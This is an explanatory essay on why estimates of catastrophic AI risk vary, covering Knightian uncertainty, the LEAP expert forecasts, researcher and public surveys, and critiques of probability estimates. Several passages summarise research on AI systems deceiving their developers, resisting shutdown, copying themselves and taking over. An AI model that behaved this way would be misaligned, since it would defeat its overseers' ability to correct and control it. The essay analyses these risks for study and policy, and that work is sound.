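# Uncertainty about catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies, and why it is hard to say what response they require

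## What kinds of uncertainty are involved

Some researchers think a few technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and biotechnology, could do far more harm than any ordinary accident. People disagree about how likely such harm is and what would prevent it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites two groups whose estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. Some of the disagreement is about what words mean, but much of the rest comes from several kinds of ignorance, and a method that works well for one kind can be badly misleading for another.

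Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. The two only partly overlap. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe by almost any standard, but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. Permanent rule by machines would be existential even if it killed nobody.

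There is no agreed threshold for a "very large" harm, so each study or law sets its own. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most powerful AI models, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the figure at 100 people.

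The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts about harm by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These figures are only roughly comparable, since the 62% assumes no particular pace of progress. Still, the same panel gave all three answers, so the gap does not come from optimists and pessimists disagreeing about AI.

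### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in a process whose workings people understand. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more knowledge could in principle reduce it. Lohn illustrates the difference with a die. Someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Seeing the hidden faces would settle the exact chance, but the result of the next roll would still be uncertain. A single probability stated before anyone sees those faces mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so Lohn wants analysts to report the low and high figures separately, as Belief and Plausibility.

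The boundary between chance and ignorance is less clear than the example of the die suggests. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) observed that if nature is regular, dice made alike and thrown alike will fall alike, and all chance is ignorance of the details of the throw. Knight was not satisfied with that conclusion, since people seem to know positively that nothing favours heads over tails in a coin toss. For most practical purposes the question can stay open, because a decision-maker needs to know whether anyone could learn more in time and at a bearable cost.

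Knight was mainly concerned with how people arrive at a probability. For a fair die, they can calculate it without throwing the die to check. They can't calculate the chance that a building will burn down, so an insurer has to count fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do some calculation, but there are too few similar decisions to count, so the result is an estimate, and so is any judgment of how wrong it might be.

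Knight used "risk" for cases where the odds can be calculated or estimated by counting past cases, and "uncertainty" for cases where neither is possible. A business can turn risk into a fixed cost. A fire insurer, for example, does not know which houses will burn but knows roughly how many, so it can predict its total losses. Nobody can do this for a situation unlike any other. Knight admitted that there is no sharp line between the two, and that the distinction makes no difference to how a person acts when facing a single isolated decision. But he thought sensible people rarely treat a decision as wholly isolated, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake.

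There are no past global AI catastrophes to count when estimating the probability of one, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no later cases to offset the loss. Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that can be measured and "uncertainty" for those that cannot, so most of what people now call AI risk is uncertainty in his sense.

### Credence

Knight also noticed that people facing a unique decision form a probability anyway and act on it. Philosophers call this probability a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The 62% above is the median of many credences.

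Those who hold that a person can always state a probability tend to argue from the choices people make. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 billion. For someone who weighs losses by their probability, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss exceeds 1 in 1,000. A person who declines has acted as if the chance were lower, whether or not any number came to mind. Orthodox decision theory, as Helgeson (2018) explains in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, likewise assumes that a decision-maker's beliefs fix a single probability for each way the world might turn out. The rational choice is then the act with the best average result, weighted by those probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) raise the suspicion that methods meant to do without probabilities may still rely on them. For example, a planner who counts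 the scenarios in which a policy turns out well may have tacitly assumed that all the scenarios are equally likely.

Some opponents argue that an event without comparable trials has no probability to state. They take the frequentist view, which Mises Daily finds in the work of the economist Ludwig von Mises, that a probability is the frequency that a long series of trials settles towards. This may be right about probabilities in the world, but it does not apply to credences, which are facts about how confident people are.

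The harder objection is that even if a probability can be given, it may not be very informative. Consider a favourite example of Knight's, an urn of red and black balls. One person has counted equal numbers of each, while another knows only that both colours are present. Both put the chance of drawing red at 0.5. Someone then draws ten balls, putting each one back, and all ten are red. The person who counted still says 0.5, but the other, if every mixture seemed equally likely at the start, should move to 11/12, or about 0.92. (The rule is the number of reds plus one, divided by the number of draws plus two.) The original 0.5 did not show that ten draws would change one person's estimate so much and leave the other's the same.

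Lohn similarly complains that when AI forecasts are made mostly in ignorance, it may be unclear what a stated probability means or how to calculate it. One expert may be reporting the strength of the evidence and another a best bet. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to, because someone can accept that everyone has some credence to act on and still want to know what it is based on before anyone else relies on it.

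### Deep uncertainty

Knight's manufacturer at least knows what a factory does and what a profit is worth, but in long-range policy such things are often unknown or disputed, as well as the probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to feed into it, and the value of the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so two parties with conflicting models face deep uncertainty even if each is sure of its own.

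Other authors draw the boundary differently. Helgeson includes doubt about which actions are available, now and later, and what their results would be. Mogensen and Thorstad quote an encyclopedia definition under which people can list the plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood, or know only that they do not know. This definition is strict, because anyone who thinks human extinction is less likely than a large cyberattack does not meet it, at least for that pair of outcomes. The RAND version suits AI better because it allows for partial knowledge, and because so much of the argument about AI is over models and values.

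*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) gives a modest example. A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, including some its makers never trained it for. Once such a system can write code, anyone can foresee that someone will trick it into writing malware, but it is far from clear how to estimate the probability of this before the system is widely used. The system's flexibility also makes it hard to say who would be harmed, or how badly.

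### Four questions about AI

The unknowns about AI can be sorted into four questions: what systems will be able to do, whether and how that leads to disaster, how people will react, and what any remedy would achieve. People often argue as if answering one of these questions settles the others.

The uncertainty that gets the most attention is how capable AI will become. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates dramatically. But forecasters disagree about the risk even when they assume the same level of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine a world in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. That assumption raised the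 median estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%, a large increase that still makes such a catastrophe unlikely, and the forecasters continued to disagree. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

That expectation is about how people will act, which is no easier to forecast than what machines will do. The median expert on the panel gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters drew opposite conclusions when the developer Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model. Some took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon step in, while others argued that such restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

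Uncertainty about remedies means not knowing whether a proposed measure would lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it. This uncertainty would remain even if we could correctly forecast how people will react. The million-dollar precaution described earlier was assumed to work, but no proposed remedy for AI is guaranteed to. Keeping a powerful model off the market might deny it to criminals, but it might also deny it to the people who defend networks against them. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* lists uncertainty about remedies first in its short definition of deep uncertainty, where it is described as not knowing or agreeing on the best model for relating actions to consequences. It is also half of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, because governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work.

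Fortunately, one can also sometimes learn what a measure would do under each set of conditions while knowing very little about which conditions will come. Helgeson describes a stylised study of Boston's water supply in which researchers worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would push the reservoirs below 95% reliability, without needing to know how likely those combinations were.

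### A roulette wheel, cybercrime and loss of control

Roulette is an easy case. A European wheel has 37 slots, so we can calculate that the chance of any one number is 1/37. A winning $1 bet on a single number pays $35, so the average result is a loss of 1/37 of a dollar, or about 2.7 cents. Nobody disputes the model, the odds or the value of a dollar, so a credence of 1/37 is as informative as a credence can be. Almost all the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a casino removes most of that by taking many bets. A little epistemic uncertainty remains because the wheel might be crooked, but enough recorded spins would show whether it is.

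Next year's losses from cybercrime are harder to predict, though an insurer might still cover them. Lohn points out that intrusions are common enough to yield statistics and follow chains of events that analysts can reason about. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI for 2025, about double the figure for 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecasts for 2026 were $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress; for 2028 they were $35 billion and $50 billion. The midpoints between those years give about $30 billion and $40 billion for 2027. In Knight's terms, these forecasts combine counting past cases with an estimate about AI.

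But those are only the losses that victims report to one agency. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 estimates and finds that global figures range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Its own estimate, which includes spending on defence, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Much of the uncertainty about next year's costs therefore comes from not knowing last year's. GovAI calculates that a 20% rise would add $100 billion, enough to reach the level at which some AI companies say they would take further precautions, but the data are too patchy to detect such a rise directly. Better surveys would reduce this part of the uncertainty, so it is epistemic in the full sense.

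Another kind of uncertainty concerns loss of control over a future AI system. The security association ASIS International, summarising the international report, describes this as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be expensive or impossible. It could happen passively, as people hand over decisions until oversight is no longer practical, or actively, as a system works around the people supervising it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a scale by Stix and colleagues (2025), ranging from minor deviations that people can easily interrupt to severe losses that persist. Minor deviations can be counted as they occur, but nobody knows how well that count would predict a severe loss of control.

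Experiments supply some numbers, such as the evidence Lohn mentions that models keep up a deception 85% of the time. Within the experiment, that figure resembles a roulette frequency, because researchers can repeat the trial. It does not give the chance that a later system will deceive its developers outside the laboratory, or show how society would respond. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties that could contribute to active loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and judged that the evidence makes such loss of control "weakly plausible". They explicitly mean this as a grade for the evidence, which comes from systems available up to mid-2025, and not as a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to get such grounds for the most dangerous properties.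 This uncertainty is reducible in principle, but that is little help in practice because the most informative experiment would be the accident itself.

All the parts of the RAND definition apply. In the research behind the 250-fold gap, the two groups disagreed about the model. The more worried group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics held that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Experts also disagree about the odds, with some calling loss of control implausible and others thinking it likely enough to take seriously. People who agreed on both would still have to decide how much present benefit to give up for a smaller chance of a permanent loss, and no experiment can settle that choice.

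## What researchers, forecasters and the public believe

The most detailed recent forecasts of AI risk come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute recruited more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also recruited about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts. The ninth round of questions, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and focused on risk.

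The institute's gravest question was how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. It asked for forecasts in two scenarios, the rapid one already described and a slow one in which AI in 2030 is still only an assistant to human workers. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The chances by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. The risk is therefore about twelve times higher in the rapid scenario by 2030 but five times higher by 2100, presumably because slow progress until 2030 still leaves seventy years for AI to become dangerous.

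The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Part of the disagreement about AI's share was over what counts as an AI catastrophe, since a war that AI helped to start could be classified either way. Forecasters who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they found it hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the other main causes as separate dangers.

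The median expert saw a 62% chance of the smaller harm event, which has a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters agreed that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These figures are approximate because the medians may belong to different people. The most commonly expected cause was a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The median expert also saw about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

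A median forecast doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across the panel's first three waves. Profession explained very little. When computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were compared question by question, about 8% of the comparisons showed significant differences, while chance alone would produce about 5%. Those early questions were mostly about progress and adoption, so professions may differ more over catastrophe.

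### The wording error in the first LEAP report

In its first LEAP report, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. It had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the preceding years. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of an online forum, noticed the problem, and another member, titotal, explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

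Suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens and to report it mistakenly 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. That figure is still a probability, whereas the institute had asked for a share of votes. Someone certain that 30% of panellists will choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone for whom 30% is only a best guess. The question ran to more than three pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it, so nobody can now tell which question respondents were answering when they gave the 23% figure.

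The institute corrected the text but defended the form of the question, arguing that a vote can be counted in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. It added that its main findings did not depend on this item, which was one of 18. titotal accepted much of this but wanted the institute to ask directly for the chance of rapid progress, with the question about the vote as a supplement.

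The mistake does not affect the catastrophe forecasts in Wave 9, because the institute asked about likelihoods directly there. But combining the 2% and the 10% into one overall forecast requires the chance of each scenario, and the 23% can't safely be used for that. A reader who is nearly sure of rapid progress would take a figure close to 10% from LEAP, while one who thinks it almost impossible would take a figure closer to 2%.

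### Specialists and the wider field

People who work full-time on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers that attendees allowed the organisers to publish ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine were 70% or higher.

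The organisers had asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, so the 25% is not strictly a forecast about AI. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today.

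Few people would attend such a summit unless they already thought the risk was large. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by leading proponents of those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even this group, which agreed that the danger is serious, disagreed about what to do. About 73% wanted more effort spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The average answer slightly favoured less effort on preventing takeover by AI systems themselves, and only 15% named technical safety research among the areas most in need of significantly more money.

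The best-known survey of the wider field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), dates from October 2023. The research group AI Impacts ran it, collecting answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Each researcher received one of three questions about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the question covered any future advances in AI, 5% when it covered only the next hundred years, and 10% when the cause was specified as human inability to control advanced AI.

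This last result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. But the effect is smaller than it looks. 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the broad question, and 51% did on the narrow one. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

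Everyone in the survey also received a question that assumed machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes, and the median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was again 5%. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

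Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because many questions seemed to adopt the existential-risk point of view, and some assumed that machines better than humans at everything will be built. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it because no question specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell complained that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Dietterich's objection about assumptions applies to the question on long-run outcomes, but much less to the three on extinction, which asked about future AI in general.

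Others suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the team paid people to respond. About 15% of those contacted took part, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. It also means that the overall median partly reflects the answers of people who had at most discussed the subject a few times, which supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that few respondents were carefully analysing risk.

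A survey by University College London (UCL) seems to show less concern about existential risk. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam, autumn 2025) reports on 3,718 answers from AI researchers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The team sorted the answers by hand into categories that overlap in meaning. Some answers mentioned alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) or disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most about 10% of answers, since one answer could fall under several categories. According to AI Impacts, only about 4% of the people the UCL team contacted replied, so the sample may be less representative than its size suggests.

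### Why the figures differ

The headline numbers are answers to different questions, as the table makes plain.

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Summit specialists, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | Median 25% |
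| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, UCL survey (Karanam) | Whatever worries them most about AI | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |

The UCL figure is a share of people, while the others are probabilities. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, or even 25%, and still name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate for extinction was 5%, but when they rated eleven possible problems by how much concern they deserve, false information came top, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. An open question about the greatest worry shows what is on people's minds, but not how likely they think other outcomes are.

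The forecasts also cover different outcomes. The summit specialists and the 2023 researchers gave forecasts of existential harm, which need not kill anyone, while the LEAP experts gave forecasts of mass death, from which the survivors might recover. The specialists' 25% and the LEAP experts' 10% are therefore estimates of different things, and no simple adjustment converts one into the other.

Estimates rise quickly as the threshold for catastrophe falls. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. It defined catastrophic outcomes as those causing, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts thought that, if nothing much changes, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have a greater than 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. This is hard to reconcile with the LEAP experts' estimate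 of roughly 16% for a single event on a similar financial scale by 2031. Much of the gap may arise because the MIT list includes slow harms such as inequality and unemployment, which can cost $100 billion without any single event.

The wording of a question can greatly affect forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart, and the researchers did not know why. On the question about tasks, people who were given a year and asked for a probability put the milestone about 34 years away, while those who were given a probability and asked for a year put it about 17 years away.

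The choice of respondents can matter just as much. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains a large part of the difference, since people with no interest in AI risk seldom attend events about it. It is not the whole explanation, because the organisers had added a qualification to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced since the earlier survey.

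### The debate between sceptics and the concerned

Differences in wording and sampling cannot explain why informed people give very different answers to the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the study behind the 250-fold gap that Lohn cites, investigated the reasons for such disagreement. It followed up a 2022 forecasting tournament that had exposed a similar split. In April and May 2023, researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

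For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would most change each side's mind. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

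Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement does not seem to come from ignorance of the other side's case. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They differed over what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

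The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics also regarded their own forecasts for this century as worryingly high. The sceptics expected any disaster to come much later than the concerned group did, but they were not confident that AI would turn out well.

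The search for cruxes was less successful. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap. This may be unsurprising, because if a single observation could settle the matter, people who had thought about its likely result would already disagree less. The two groups also mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants wanted to know how research on aligning AI with human intentions would go, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies or power-seeking AI systems would actually appear. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from knowing whether their own peers had changed their minds.

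This reflected a disagreement about method. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. One reader of the study argued in the sceptics' favour that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to be an exception. Another replied, in effect, that anyone predicting a break with history has to argue at length, while those who expect things to continue can simply point to the past. Both points seem right to me, but neither shows how large the risk is.

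The 250-fold gap does not show how much informed people normally disagree, because the researchers recruited only 22 participants and chose them for their strong disagreement. The sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters and the concerned participants were all specialists, so the study cannot separate the effect of holding a view from the effect of belonging to a profession or social circle.

### Familiarity with safety research

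In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. By contrast, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. The respondents fell into two loose camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Many did not know basic AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, or knew only the name. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term,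 but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, so the concern may come before the knowledge. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's work.

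Two other results suggest that more reading would not bring people closer to agreement. Field gave participants a short passage to read, in some cases a warning about AI by a leading researcher, and their opinions hardly changed. The sceptics in the debate study spent about 80 hours on the subject, and their opinions hardly changed either. But not everyone is firmly in one camp. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

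### The public

Polls of the public usually measure worry rather than how probable people think a catastrophe is. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely. The two results are compatible, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely. Only 6% of voters in the second poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

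Although the public is worried about AI, its median forecast for the LEAP harm event was only 35%, compared with 62% for the experts. A median doesn't show how high the highest answers were, and this one would be the same whether the most worried quarter of the public said 60% or 99%. The LEAP public sample is also unusual because it consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies, whose answers the institute reweighted to match the national population. Ordinary Americans and AI researchers overlap in what they worry about. Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, and malicious use was also the most common concern in the UCL survey.

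It is harder to find out how many people have no settled view, because pollsters handle such answers differently. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the option in between. People who choose that option may be sure that they feel both. Some charts do not show undecided people separately. In one from Pew's survey of 22–28 June 2026, 63% of Americans aged 65 and over expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The other 37% includes people who expect more jobs, expect little change, are not sure or did not answer.

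The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* reports a survey of 1,320 American adults, conducted between 16 June and 19 July 2026. It has a separate "Not sure" column that combines "don't know", "not sure" and refusals to answer, so the column alone does not show whether someone was torn, uninterested or unwilling to say. The centre includes these people in the total when it calculates percentages, which avoids inflating the shares for other answers. Since 1,241 of the respondents had also taken part in the previous wave, the centre could in principle see whether the same people make up their minds over time.

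YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology will end the human race and 45% were not, while about 14% gave neither answer. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, 51% were not, and about 6% gave neither answer. People with industry experience seem more likely to have an opinion, but hardly more likely to be worried.

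Some of the 14% who were unsure may have weighed the arguments and found them balanced, and others may never have thought about the question, so their answer should not be recorded as a belief that the chance is one in two. People who are unsure about extinction can still have views on policy. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of Americans chose "too fast" in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, more than were concerned about human survival.

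## Whether forecasts of catastrophe deserve weight

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any estimates of AI risk. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using such forecasts privately. But they think a government should not restrict what people do because of a number that nobody can justify.

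The exact probability of a catastrophe matters a lot if governments weigh harms by how likely they are. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people would then count as much as 80 million certain deaths, and a 0.01% chance as much as 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor expect anyone who accepts a 1% chance of extinction to consider drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They say a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment, but they think all three fail for extinction by AI.

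### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or whether people would lose control of it.

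Even plentiful data may reveal little about extremes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal takes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular curve, and extends the curve to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause human extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the curve fits the data over a thousandfold range of deaths and the calculation extends it by a further factor of ten million. A slight downward bend in that extension would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

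In a published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a technical product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, pointed out that many serious risks have no clear reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, for example, but governments still need some idea of how likely a conflict is to turn nuclear. The manager also gave the example of the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, when commentators were contradicting one another. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February.

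That is a good reason to state probabilities, even for an unusual event. But countries have invaded their neighbours many times, and in this case forecasters could watch the troops gather. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and that forecasting works for many political events that look unique. They claim that extinction by AI is much further from past experience than any of those events, and the Ukraine forecasts do not refute that claim.

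### Theory

A good theory can support a forecast of something that has never been observed. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to destroy civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin global agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting estimate because it describes a purely physical system. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than those used for asteroids. Even if it were correct, it would not show whether people could control such an AI.

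The usual reply is that a forecaster can still break the problem into steps and estimate each one. One reader of their essay estimated five steps: that someone builds AI as capable as people (95%), that this AI acts as a powerful agent before it becomes easy to make safe (65%), that attempts to make it safe fail (20%), that it is able to take over (50%), and that no well-behaved AI stops it (15%). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives a risk of about 0.9%.

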